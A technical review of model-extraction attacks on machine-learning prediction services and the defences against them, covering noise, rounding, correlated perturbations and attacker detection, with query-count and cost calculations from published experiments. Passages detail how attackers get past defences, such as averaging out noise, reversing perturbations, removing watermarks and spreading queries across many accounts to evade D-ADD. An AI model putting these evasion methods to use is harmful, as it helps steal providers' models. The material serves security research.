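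Once the scores are this noisy, hiding them adds little protection. An attacker who sees only the sign of each noisy score, but already knows roughly where the boundary is, can query on the boundary and needs about π/2 times as many answers (57% more) as one who sees the scores. The boundary attack on the randomised classifier had the same factor. Hiding exact scores, by contrast, changes the number of queries needed from fixed to logarithmic.

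### Larger inputs and logistic scores

The number of queries falls with the square of the input length R, so inputs ten times as long need a hundredth of the queries. In the example, the formula would give 16 queries instead of 1,600. That is fewer than the number of unknowns, so the attacker would need about 64, as many as with exact scores. Longer inputs don't help estimate the offset, because it adds the same amount to every score, but it is a single number, and averaging σ²/ε² = 25 answers is enough to estimate it.

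Adding noise of fixed size to a linear score therefore protects the model only if the inputs are limited in range. Some features, such as age or a yes-or-no answer, have natural limits, and a server can reject values outside a set range.

Logistic regression seems to impose its own limit. The attacker can convert each returned probability p back into the linear score z = w·x + b, but a small error σ in p becomes an error of about σ/(p(1−p)) in z. This error is smallest at p = ½, where the logistic curve is steepest, and grows near 0 and 1, where the curve is almost flat.

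| Linear score z | Probability p | Error in z | Error as a share of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 4.3σ | 8.5σ |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 6.7σ | 4.5σ |
| 3 | 0.953 | 22σ | 7.4σ |
| 6 | 0.998 | 405σ | 68σ |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000σ | 2,200σ |

Making an input longer raises z, but once z passes about 1.5, the error grows faster than the signal. The error in z is smallest at p = ½, but even there it is 4σ, which multiplies the number of queries by 16. With noise of 0.05 on the probability and inputs of standard length, the attacker needs at least 25,600 queries instead of 1,600.

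Converting each answer separately can also fail when p is near 0 or 1. If p is 0.99 and σ is 0.05, the noise pushes the answer above 1 about 42% of the time, and no linear score corresponds to a probability above 1. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the noisy probabilities is safer because it doesn't require converting these answers.

However, the flat parts of the curve limit only the score, and a very long input can still have a score near zero if it lies almost along the decision boundary. Suppose that w has length one, the offset is zero and the attacker knows the direction of w to within 0.1. In 64 dimensions, inputs of length 80 at right angles to the estimate typically have scores of about 1 or −1, where the curve is still steep. One query along each of the 63 perpendicular axes reduces the error by a factor of three or four. The attacker can then repeat the step with inputs three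 or four times as long. About six rounds, or fewer than 400 queries, reduce the error from 0.1 to 0.0001.

This restores logarithmic growth, and here it matters that the attacker chooses each round of queries after seeing the answers to the last. Once the inputs reach the maximum length the service accepts, the number of queries grows as 1/ε² again.

### Rounding

Rounding scores to k decimals introduces errors of up to half a unit in the last place. Repeating a query doesn't reduce the error. Across varied inputs, though, the errors look much like independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 units (0.0029 for two decimals), so least squares averages most of it out.

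An attacker can gain precision by using the steps that rounding creates. Between an input with a rounded score of 0.24 and another with 0.25, there is a point where the true score is exactly 0.245. Bisection finds this point and gives an equation without rounding error, whose accuracy is limited only by the precision of the search. With d+1 suitable points, the attacker can solve for the model. Making the clone a thousand times more precise takes about ten more queries per point, or about 650 in total when d is 64.

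With rounding, the number of queries thus grows logarithmically instead of staying fixed. A rounded score is a label with many ordered classes, and an ordinary two-class label is the coarsest case. If the server adds fresh noise before it rounds, the steps blur, and the attacker has to search under boundary noise instead.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested how rounding probabilities affected their equation-solving attack on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several classes. Of the services they attacked, BigML already reported only five decimals, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

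Rounding affected the attack on decision trees differently, because that attack used the score to recognise which leaf an input had reached, and rounding can give different leaves the same score. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely damaged the attack. Regression trees were unaffected because each leaf had its own output value, which Tramèr and colleagues did not round.

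Neural networks can be cloned from even coarser scores. In *ES Attack*, rounding scores to two decimals made almost no difference to the clones, whose best accuracy rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Targets of unknown shape

The results so far assume the attacker knows that the score is linear. *Model privacy* (Wang et al., 2026) also considers targets about which the attacker knows only that similar inputs have similar scores. It measures the clone's error as the average squared difference from the target. Utility loss, U, is the average squared error in the service's answers, so it equals σ² for independent noise. As in the paper's theorem on shifted boundaries, the attacker sends n random inputs in one batch.

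One theorem covers an attacker who uses the *nearest-neighbour* method, which predicts the score of a new input by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. The results are for the best choice of k and the worst-case target among those whose scores change at no more than a fixed rate. The table omits constants, and its last column gives the number of queries needed to reduce the squared error to ε².

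| Server | Squared error after n queries | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | At most n^(−2/d) | At most 1/ε^d |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | U/ε^(d+2) |
| Constant offset | U | No number is enough if ε² is well below U |

Independent noise multiplies the number of queries by U/ε², or σ²/ε², just as it does for linear models. The reason is also the same, since the attacker needs σ²/ε² noisy answers to get each accurate value. Here, though, the number of queries already grows as a power of 1/ε without noise, so noise raises that power by two rather than introducing polynomial growth.

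A constant offset is much more effective, as it is when the server shifts a classifier's boundary. Averaging neighbours can't remove an error they all share. Up to constant factors, no other defence does better against this attacker, because the error in a nearest-neighbour prediction includes the average of k perturbations, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The nearest-neighbour method does not subtract the offset, but an attacker who knows its size can.

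Further theorems apply to every method of analysing the answers. They give each target a smoothness α, where α = 1 is the case above and a smaller α allows more abrupt changes. The squared error is of order n^(−2α/d) with exact scores and (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)) with independent noise, if the noise is not negligible. The noise again multiplies the number of queries by σ²/ε².

In the theorem for exact scores, the attacker can choose the queries in advance. For noisy scores, Wang and colleagues prove that no strategy beats random inputs by more than a constant factor, even one that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The limit on what an attacker can gain by choosing queries carefully therefore also applies to these more flexible targets.

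### Leading the attacker to overfit

With all these defences, the clone's average error is at most about the utility loss. *Order Disguise*, also from Wang and colleagues, can raise the error above that by exploiting the attacker's method.

The target is a polynomial in one variable, and the attacker doesn't know its degree. The attacker fits a polynomial of each degree up to some limit and scores each by its average squared error on the answers plus a penalty that rises with the degree. The polynomial with the lowest total becomes the clone. The penalty should prevent *overfitting*, or choosing a complicated curve that follows noise in the data.

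After receiving the whole batch of queries, the server computes its perturbations as follows.

1. It picks a degree k that is at least the target's own degree and below the attacker's limit.
2. It computes x^k for every query x in the batch.
3. It fits the best polynomial of degree below k to these values and keeps what is left over.
4. It scales the values from steps 2 and 3 to the same overall size, adds them, and scales the sum so that its average square is U. It then adds the result to the true scores.

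The perturbed answers lie exactly on a polynomial of degree k. No lower-degree polynomial can match the leftover part from step 3, so every simpler fit has a visible error. If U is large enough to outweigh the penalty, the attacker chooses degree k and fits the perturbed answers perfectly. The clone is then the target plus the polynomial the server added.

On the batch, that added polynomial has an average square of U. Elsewhere it can be much larger, because high powers of x are largest at extreme inputs, which a batch may not contain. For example, if inputs between 0 and 1 follow the Beta(1,3) distribution, only one in a thousand exceeds 0.9, and the largest of 100 queries is typically about 0.81. If k is 20, the average square of x^k is then about 2 in a million over the batch but about 81 in a million over the whole distribution. A perturbation proportional to x^20 would therefore cause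 a squared error in the clone of nearly 40 times the utility loss.

The theorem generalises this for attackers who consider higher degrees as the number of queries grows. For Gaussian inputs, the clone's squared error is at least of order (ln n)²·U, so it grows relative to the utility loss as the attacker sends more queries. Without a defence, the attacker recovers the polynomial exactly from a small number of queries.

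Wang and colleagues simulated the defence with the target (2x−1)², inputs from the same Beta distribution and batches of 20 to 500 queries. The attacker considered polynomial degrees up to the cube root of the number of queries, so at most 4 for 100 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Independent noise with U = 0.25, about as strong as the signal, hardly helped the provider. Of the defences tested, only Order Disguise made the clone's error larger than the utility loss.

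They also tried a similar idea on linear models with 40 features, of which 15 were relevant. The attackers had 50 queries and used methods that discard features. The server moved its answers towards what a model with only some of the relevant features would return. The attackers then selected the wrong features, and their clones had larger errors than under any other defence tested.

Order Disguise depends on knowing how the attacker will analyse the answers. An attacker who already knows the target's degree, and fits only that degree, ignores the leftover part from step 3 whenever k is higher. The server also needs the whole batch before it can calculate any of the perturbations, so the defence doesn't work when queries arrive one at a time. Because the perturbations depend on the batch, an attacker who includes the same input in two different batches will usually see two different scores,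 which reveals the defence unless the server stores its answers.

### Noise linked across answers

A provider who knows nothing about the attacker's method can still make the errors in different answers correlated. Wang and colleagues analyse a version in which the correlation between the errors in answers i and j falls off slowly, as |i−j|^(−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ makes the correlation fall more slowly.

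Averaging n answers reduces the variance of the error by a factor of n if the errors are independent, but only by about n^γ with correlated noise of this kind. At γ = 0.2, averaging 10,000 answers reduces the variance only about sixfold. To estimate one score to an accuracy of 0.01 when σ is 0.05, an attacker needs 25 answers if the noise is independent and, ignoring constants, nearly ten million if it is correlated.

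For the flexible targets of smoothness α, correlated noise adds a term of order σ²·n^(−γ) to the squared error the clone would have under independent noise. This holds however the attacker analyzes the answers, as long as the queries are random and sent in one batch. The added term changes the rate only if γ is less than 2α/(2α+d), where d is the number of inputs. With α = 1, this threshold is ½ for two inputs and about 0.03 for 64. Targets with many inputs are already so slow to learn that only extremely persistent correlation worsens the rate.

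Correlated errors affect linear targets much less. The estimate of w_j multiplies each error by the j-th feature and averages the products. If the features are random with mean zero, these products are uncorrelated even though the errors are correlated. Estimating the weights therefore still takes about dσ²/ε² queries, and only the offset becomes hard to find.

When queries arrive in a batch, the server can hinder the attacker more by ordering the errors by input value instead of by query order. Neighbouring inputs then get similar errors, which look like a real feature of the target. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results for evenly spaced queries in one dimension, where the attacker's error shrinks as n^(−2αγ/(2α+γ)), more slowly than n^(−γ).

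An attacker who sends queries one at a time and waits for each answer may escape this. The server must answer each query before the next arrives, so it can link the errors only by the order of the queries, which the attacker controls. For example, the attacker could follow every new input with the same reference input. The two errors are similar, so subtracting one answer from the other removes much of the noise. The differences show how the target's output varies across inputs, leaving only its overall level uncertain.

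The provider could respond by computing the noise from the input with a secret function, so that nearby inputs get similar errors no matter when they arrive. The server would, in effect, answer from a slightly different model. Wang and colleagues suggest using game theory to study how attackers and providers respond to each other, but the best strategy for either side is still unknown.

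## Experiments on linear classifiers

Researchers have tested two of these kinds of noise on linear classifiers: labels flipped independently at a fixed rate, and labels that are least reliable near the boundary. The results mostly agree with the theory. With 40% of labels flipped, copying a 64-feature model to high precision still cost less than $4. Attacks based on bisection failed under boundary noise. An averaging attack worked, but needed about $1,000 in queries to produce a precise copy.

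### Simulated targets

Chen and colleagues tested dimension coupling, their method of combining two-dimensional searches, on simulated halfspaces with 25, 50 and 1,000 dimensions. The server flipped each label independently. They compared the method with four others:

- *Random sampling* draws queries uniformly from the unit sphere.
- *Uncertainty sampling* fits a linear classifier to the answers so far and queries random points on its boundary.
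- *Query by bagging* trains 20 classifiers on different samples of the answers. From 1,000 candidate queries, it sends the one on which they disagree most.
- *Majority voting* uses the same two-dimensional searches as dimension coupling but repeats each query.

At a flip rate of 0.1, each method could use 800 queries in 25 dimensions and 1,800 in 50. Dimension coupling ended with about a hundredth of the geometric error of random sampling, uncertainty sampling and query by bagging. It also ran about 100 times faster, because those three methods have to retrain a classifier after every answer.

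Chen and colleagues compared dimension coupling only with majority voting in the test with 1,000 dimensions, using up to 100,000 queries, because the other methods were too slow. For the same number of queries, dimension coupling had about a tenth of majority voting's error at a flip rate of 0.01 and about a thousandth at 0.2.

Such large accuracy ratios exaggerate the difference in the number of queries needed. When error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, a modest saving in queries corresponds to a large gain in accuracy. The capacity limit implies that reducing the error a thousandfold in 1,000 dimensions takes at least 36,000 queries at a flip rate of 0.2. If dimension coupling was a thousand times more accurate after 100,000 queries, it must have matched the voting attack's final error by about query 64,000. The voting attack therefore needed at least 1.6 times as many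 queries to reach the same error, but not necessarily a thousand times as many. Random sampling, by contrast, would need at least 100 times as many queries to close a hundredfold gap, because its error falls at best in inverse proportion to the number of queries.

Voting did badly because repeating queries left few distinct ones for each search. A budget of 100,000 queries allows about 100 for each of the 999 searches. If the attacker repeats every query 17 times, they can make only about six different queries per search, enough to narrow a direction down to about 0.05. About 15 of the 5,900 votes would probably still be wrong.

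### A method that cannot tolerate noise

Chen and colleagues left one competitor out of the noisy tests, the *spectral* method from *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015). The same three researchers had proposed the randomised-classifier defence a year earlier.

The method keeps track of all the weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. This set has an awkward shape, so the method approximates it by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. It then sends a query that cuts the ellipsoid in half across its longest available axis. If it cut across shorter axes instead, the ellipsoid could become very thin in some directions while remaining long in others. The attacker would then still not know w, even though the ellipsoid's volume would be tiny.

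Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method with exact answers on random targets in d = 25, 50 and 75 dimensions, and found that the error after m queries was about e^(−m/(2d)). Reaching error ε therefore takes about 2d·ln(1/ε) queries, only 39% more than the leading term of the counting bound, d·log₂(1/ε). In 25 dimensions, the method needed less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty sampling to reach an error of 0.0001.

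A single false answer ruins the attack. At a flip rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 900 queries receives nine false answers on average and has about a one in 8,500 chance of receiving none.

### Real datasets and their prices

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran both methods against classifiers trained on real data. They priced each query at $0.0001, Amazon's rate at the time for single predictions. The largest model had 64 inputs and was trained on handwritten digits.

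Without noise, the spectral method copied the digits model to a geometric error of 0.0001 with 900 queries, which cost $0.09. It always finished in under two minutes.

As a baseline, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran an older attack by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, which uses line searches to find where the label changes. The number of queries the attack needs depends on the smallest weight in the model, and it works only if all the answers are correct. The table gives the results without noise. The counts for dimension coupling are calculated from the published ratios between the two methods.

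| Dataset | Spectral method, error 0.001 | Dimension coupling, error 0.01 | Lowd and Meek | Error of Lowd and Meek's clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 135 | 113 | 189 | 0.071 |
| Breast cancer | 300 | 295 | 940 | 0.162 |
| Digits | 700 | 717 | 1,879 | 0.665 |

An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, so that clone would disagree with the target on more than a fifth of random points. But Lowd and Meek did not design their attack to minimise geometric error, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

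The table also shows that the spectral method achieved ten times the precision of dimension coupling on these datasets with a similar number of queries, whereas Chen and colleagues found dimension coupling more accurate in simulations, even without noise. An attacker who trusts the server's answers might therefore prefer the spectral method.

Dimension coupling was the only usable attack when answers were noisy. At a flip rate of 0.4, it needed 36,546 queries to copy the digits model to an error of 0.0001. Those queries cost $3.65 at $0.0001 each, or about $18 at the $0.0005 that Microsoft charged. The attacks with noisy answers took 1 to 20 minutes, depending on the flip rate.

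Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that noise increased the number of queries about fortyfold, roughly the ratio of 36,546 to 900. But those numbers come from different algorithms. A fairer comparison starts from the 717 queries that dimension coupling needed without noise to reach an error of 0.01. Making the clone 100 times more precise should add about 6.6 queries to each of the 63 searches, for a total of about 1,140. On this estimate, noise multiplied the number of queries by 32. The capacity limit predicts a factor of about 34.

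### How close the attack came to the minimum

The next table compares the measured number of queries with the theory for the same task, which has 64 dimensions, an error of 0.0001 and a flip rate of 0.4. All the other figures were calculated for this report, with a 5% chance of failure. In the voting rows, the attacker is assumed to start from the 900-query spectral method.

| Method | Queries | Price |
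|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, published guarantee | 1.8 million | $176 |
| Majority vote, exact binomial probabilities | 330,000 | $33 |
| Repeat until one label leads by 25 | 112,500 | $11 |
| Dimension coupling, measured | 36,546 | $3.65 |
| Minimum from the capacity argument | 27,000–29,000 | $2.70–$2.90 |

A provider who relied on the published guarantee for voting would overestimate the cost of the attack by a factor of nearly 50.

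Dimension coupling used only about 30% more queries than the minimum. Almost none of this excess comes from noise, because even without noise the method needs an estimated 1,140 queries, 36% more than the noise-free minimum of about 840. The excess probably comes from dividing the problem into two-dimensional searches, each of which has to be more accurate than the final clone.

### Tests of noise near the boundary

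Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested the randomised-classifier defence. They used the server's error rate on boundary queries to infer that dimension coupling and majority voting would fail, and did not measure the quality of the resulting clones.

The averaging attack recovered the model with a geometric error of about 0.1 using at most about 10,000 queries, which cost $1. Reducing the error to about 0.001 took about 10 million queries and cost $1,000. Without a defence, the spectral method reached an error of about 0.001 on the digits model for seven cents.

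Even $1,000 may be too low for the digits model. The typical-case formula for averaging gives about 10,000 queries for 64 dimensions at an error of 0.1, which agrees with the experiment. At an error of 0.001, it gives 100 million queries. The published figure of 10 million is closer to what the formula gives for a model with about ten features.

In theory, an attack using boundary queries would be cheaper than averaging. For the same 64 dimensions and precision, the 620,000 queries calculated earlier for τ = 0.01 would cost $62, but this attack remains untested.

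In their original tests, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues typically found a tenfold increase in error, which looks more favourable to the provider but doesn't show how many more queries would remove the extra error. An attacker would need a few more queries per dimension if the number of queries grows logarithmically, but 100 times as many queries if it grows as 1/ε².

Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL, which randomises labels only within a fixed distance of the boundary, on logistic regression models with 109 and 113 input features. They used data on people's incomes and on poisonous mushrooms, and measured how often the clone's predictions matched the target's. They report that BDPL was effective. Their attacker chose its queries by line search, which resembles bisection and is similarly vulnerable to false answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about BDPL's main weakness, which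 is that an attacker can take a majority vote among neighbouring points.

### Knowing when to stop

Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted queries until the geometric error reached the chosen value, then stopped the attack. Calculating that error requires the true weights, which a real attacker doesn't have.

They also tried stopping once the estimate had barely moved for several iterations in a row, a rule that an attacker could use. The main text describes the results for the spectral method as comparable, but the detailed figures are less encouraging. On the digits model, waiting for ten stable iterations ended the attack after 493 queries with an error of 0.0077. Waiting for 20 took 503 queries and reduced the error only to 0.0073, while reaching 0.001 took 700. The rule may have stopped too early because each query mainly narrows one direction, so ten small changes in a row reveal little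 about the other 54 directions. The rule did better on the three other datasets, with errors between 0.0012 and 0.0047.

The rule failed completely for dimension coupling because the estimate changed greatly between iterations. This is expected, since the method does not produce an estimate of the whole weight vector until its last search.

An attacker using dimension coupling could instead make each search as accurate as the method's proof requires. For 64 dimensions, each search must be 315 times more accurate than the final clone. At a flip rate of 0.4, even the best possible two-dimensional searches would then need about 61,000 queries in total, or $6. An attacker who wants a guarantee therefore needs more than the measured 36,546 queries.

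Alternatively, the attacker can test the finished clone. Random test queries are useless because a clone with an error of 0.0001 disagrees with the target on only about one random input in 31,000, and the server's false answers would hide those few cases. The following calculation suggests that an attacker who can construct inputs, instead of drawing them at random, could test the clone with far fewer queries.

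1. The attacker chooses 63 axes at right angles to each other and to the clone's weight vector.
2. On each axis, the attacker takes a point at distance one from the origin and moves it by 0.0000126 to either side of the clone's boundary. This gives two queries per axis.
3. If the target labels both points as the clone does, the clone's error along that axis is no more than about 0.0000126.
4. If all 63 axes pass, the errors combine to at most about 0.0001.

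Without noise, the attack takes 126 queries. At a flip rate of 0.4, the attacker can repeat each query until one label leads by 20, which takes about 12,600 queries in total and costs $1.26. If an axis fails, the attacker knows where to search further. The number of test queries doesn't depend on ε, so testing the clone adds to the total number of queries without changing how that total grows with ε.

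Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave the attack the flip rate in advance. This is a smaller problem, because an attacker can measure a flip rate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.01 by sending one query 2,400 times, which costs $0.24.

### Other limits of the experiments

Geometric error is a strict measure of a linear clone, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that it often has no direct relationship with how well a model predicts ordinary inputs. If most loan applications are far from the boundary, for example, a clone with a fairly large geometric error may still give the right answer for nearly all of them. An attacker who only wants a substitute for the service might therefore need far fewer queries than these experiments suggest.

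The servers in these tests also answered every query, however strange. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the invented queries with the training data for three datasets, using a statistical test for whether two sets of points have the same average. For both the spectral method and dimension coupling, the test clearly distinguished the invented queries from real data every time. A provider could try to reject such inputs, but legitimate customers may also send unusual ones. The query counts above don't show how many queries an attacker would need if the provider rejected such inputs.

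As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the noisy experiments or extended them to much larger linear models trained on real data. Recent work on flipped labels for linear targets, such as Wang and colleagues', has been mainly theoretical.

The closest recent experiment varies what the server reveals rather than how often it is wrong. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) tests attacks on a model trained on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. In one version, the attacker sends random queries and receives only labels. In another, each answer also includes the closest input that would get the opposite label, which gives the attacker a point on the decision boundary. The experiments confirm that the two kinds of access differ qualitatively, but the growth rate is harder to measure. In the label-only version, how quickly the error fell depended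 on the attacker's choice to fit the clone by logistic regression. The measured rate therefore applies only to that attack, and a better one might need fewer queries.

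## Experiments on neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Even a modest image classifier has millions of weights, and nobody has found tight bounds on the number of queries needed to copy one. Zhao and colleagues note that current theory can't quantify how extractable such models are. Researchers therefore give the attacker a fixed number of queries and measure how good the resulting clone is.

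In these experiments, independent noise does little to stop an attacker, as the theory for simpler models predicts. Consistent errors are a greater obstacle, at least for attackers who assume the answers are correct. The strongest published defences depend mainly on recognising the attacker's queries.

### Turning accuracy into queries

An attacker usually copies a neural network by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training their own network on the results, rather than by recovering its weights. The KnockoffNets attack uses existing images as inputs, while "data-free" attacks such as DFME and DFMS generate their own. Researchers report the clone's *accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs it labels correctly, or its *fidelity*, the share on which it agrees with the target.

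Converting a loss of accuracy into a number of queries requires knowing how the clone improves as the attacker sends more queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured this for an undefended target that returns only labels. The target sorts small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 93.6% accuracy. The table gives the clone's accuracy for three sources of images.

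| Queries | Target's own training images | Similar images from another dataset | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.5% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| 10,000 | 93.1% | 85.9% | 78.5% |
| 20,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 78.9% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.7% | 78.5% |

Suppose a defence lowers the clone's accuracy by one percentage point when the attacker queries with images from another dataset. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 queries adds 2.4 points, so in that range the attacker could make up the loss with about a third more queries. The clone improves more slowly between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, where making up the loss would take about 70% more. With generated images, accuracy stops rising after 10,000 queries, so further queries would not make up the loss.

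The conversion also assumes that noisy answers only slow the clone down. If they lead it towards a different model, extra queries won't help. Researchers have to vary the number of queries while the defence is on to tell these cases apart, and they seldom do. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) counts the observations an attack needs to bring its loss below 0.001, but it studies linear optimisation rather than neural networks, and it tests the defence with fixed query budgets.

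One countermeasure is to withhold scores, which can increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Oliynyk and colleagues list results for an earlier attack that used unrelated images. With probabilities, the attack reached a fidelity of 77% after 10,000 queries. With labels alone, it reached 64% after 10,000 queries and 78% after 30,000, so hiding the probabilities roughly tripled the number of queries needed for similar fidelity.

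In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend a network by adding noise to its *logits*, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. The provider chooses how often the noisy answer should agree with the clean one, and a calibration procedure finds the amount of noise needed, with an average relative error of 0.6–1.4%. They also prove a lower bound on how many times an attacker must repeat a query to recover the clean logits for one input. The bound doesn't limit how few queries an attacker needs to train a good clone, because training doesn't require clean logits for any single input. It averages errors over different inputs, much as least squares does for a linear model.

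### Perturbing every answer

A provider can change the probabilities it returns a great deal without changing which class comes first. This matters because the probabilities of the other classes are useful to an attacker. For example, a photograph of a cat might score 85% for "cat", 12% for "dog" and almost nothing for "lorry", from which the clone can learn that cats look more like dogs than lorries. *ADS-C* (2026) cites an experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which destroying this information about the wrong classes removed most of the advantage of learning from probabilities.

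When the clone predicts probabilities p for an input and the server returns y, a training step with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes the clone's logits in the direction y−p. If the server adds a perturbation e to its answer, the direction becomes y−p+e. Perturbations that are independent and average zero largely cancel over many inputs, but if they keep pushing in the same direction, the clone learns them along with the target.

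Most perturbation defences for neural networks follow one of three older designs:

- *Lower the confidence.* Lee and colleagues (2019) move probabilities close to zero or one towards the middle.
- *Steer the training step.* Orekondy and colleagues (2020) choose the perturbation that turns the step as far as possible from its proper direction. The provider can't see the clone, so it calculates the step for a stand-in network. Mazeika and colleagues (2022) steer the step towards a direction that the provider selects.
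- *Mislead on unfamiliar inputs.* Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) leave confident answers alone. When the target is unsure, as it often is about an attacker's odd inputs, the server answers from a second model trained to be wrong.

*ADS-C* belongs to the steering family. It takes a method first developed to stop people from training on a language model's written reasoning and adapts it to classifiers. For each query, it uses a hidden stand-in network to find the change to the answer that would most harm a learner.

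In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three of the older defences against DFME on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 million queries. Without a defence, the clone's accuracy was 88%. It fell to 68% under Lee and colleagues' method, 71% under Orekondy and colleagues' and 82% under Kariyappa and Qureshi's. Because the test used a single budget, it doesn't show whether more queries would have closed these gaps.

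### Recovering the clean answers

Attackers can also adapt to a defence by trying to restore the clean answers before training. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *ModelGuard* that earlier perturbation defences can't effectively stop such attackers, and report that their own defence does much better, with less harm to users.

The simplest method is for the attacker to keep only the top label. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this removes any perturbation that leaves the top class unchanged. It takes no extra queries per input, but it discards the information in the other probabilities.

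Lukas and colleagues (2022) average the answers to several altered copies of each image. If the errors are independent, averaging over k copies divides their variance by k but requires k times as many queries. Because the copies are different inputs, this can work even if the server stores its answers and reuses them for repeated queries, just as querying x and 2x does for a halfspace.

Other attacks estimate the clean answer from the perturbed one. An attacker who knows or guesses the defence can apply it to their own models, collect pairs of clean and perturbed answers, and learn to reverse the change. D-DAE, published in 2023, trains a network to do this, while the "p-Bayes" attack from Tang and colleagues uses Bayesian estimation. This extra work runs on the attacker's own computers, so it need not increase the number of queries.

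*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on servers that watermark their answers. A watermark is a pattern of altered answers that gives the clone a hidden behavior, which the owner can later use to identify it. The watermark's success rate is the share of secret test inputs on which the clone shows this behavior, so it indicates how much of the perturbation survived. One watermark, DAWN, flips the labels of a random subset of queries. Xu and colleagues' own, Honeytrace, changes an answer more when the input resembles certain secret images. The results below are for KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10.

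| Attacker's method | Clone accuracy, DAWN | Watermark success, DAWN | Clone accuracy, Honeytrace | Watermark success, Honeytrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use answers as they are | 85.4% | 49.1% | 83.2% | 65.0% |
| Average over altered copies | 85.1% | 6.5% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| D-DAE | 85.9% | 46.8% | 61.1% | 77.4% |
| p-Bayes | 85.6% | 49.8% | 85.8% | 53.2% |
| Top label only | 81.1% | 49.4% | 81.6% | 47.8% |

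Averaging removed most of DAWN's watermark but none of Honeytrace's. This is probably because DAWN flips the answers for only some copies of an image, so the correct answers outnumber the flipped ones. Honeytrace treats all the copies alike because they resemble the secret images to about the same degree. Averaging doesn't remove errors that neighbouring inputs share, so Honeytrace's errors remain.

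Keeping only the top label lowered the clone's accuracy by about four points against DAWN. If the clone improved at the rate Oliynyk and colleagues measured for similar images, making up those four points would take a little over twice as many queries. D-DAE did badly against Honeytrace, perhaps because it had learned to reverse a different kind of perturbation. The watermarks barely reduce accuracy, so the table is better evidence about which perturbations an attacker can remove than about how much accuracy the attacker can regain.

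Attackers can also allow for noise during training, either by choosing a loss function that a few wrong labels can't dominate or by building the flip rate into the clone's predictions. As with majority voting, this can work as long as the right label is still the most common. Xu and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison.

### Recognising the attacker

A server that heavily perturbs everyone's answers will drive customers away. Recent defences therefore try to identify attackers and perturb their answers most strongly. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), Cheng and colleagues (2025) use several networks whose answers contradict one another for suspected extraction queries but remain accurate for ordinary ones.

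D-ADD checks each account's recent queries together instead of one at a time. The server stores the target model's internal representations of the account's last 16 or 32 inputs, groups them by predicted class, and compares the mean and spread of each group with those of the training data. If the difference is too large, the server returns a random label.

On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone from 87% to 12%, where guessing gives 10%. The accuracy of a clone made with the hard-label attack DFMS fell from 89% to 10%. The target's accuracy on test images didn't change. These results are weak evidence of how much noise an attack can tolerate, because a completely random label carries no information. They depend on how well the detector identifies the attacker's queries.

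That detector relies on ordinary customers' inputs resembling the training data more than the attacker's do. With the threshold set to accept 95% of customers' queries, the other 5% would get random labels. That threshold let through only 0.03% of the attacker's queries when the customers' images came from CIFAR-10's own test set, but 5.7% when they came from another source.

Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who mixes genuine CIFAR-10 images into the queries to make them look legitimate. With 5,000 genuine images included, the clone reached only 27%. Training on answers to the 5,000 genuine images alone, without a defence, gave 70%, so the disguise wasn't worthwhile.

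An attacker could do better by using many accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images, so an attacker might get roughly 16 correct answers before the window looks suspicious. Mei and colleagues expect evasion to take thousands of accounts because they assume attacks need at least 6 million queries. But their own KnockoffNets test on CIFAR-10 used only 50,000 queries, which would take about 3,000 accounts at 16 queries each. An attack with 10,000 queries would take about 600 accounts.

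Model-Guardian looks for computer-generated images, which carry faint traces of the process that made them. If it flags a query, the server adds the same constant r to every class probability and rescales the results to sum to one. With ten classes and r = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 becomes (0.9+0.5)/6, or about 0.23. The order of the classes stays the same, so a customer flagged by mistake still gets the right label. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, the server cuts the user off if it has flagged more than half of those queries.

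The full defence reduced the accuracy of DFME clones from 88% to 12%. Yang and colleagues also tested its parts separately, and clone accuracy was 54% with perturbation alone and 15% with detection alone. Detection works so well at least partly because the server can cut off the attacker. DFME had a budget of 20 million queries, 400 times as many as the server allows before it checks whether to end the service.

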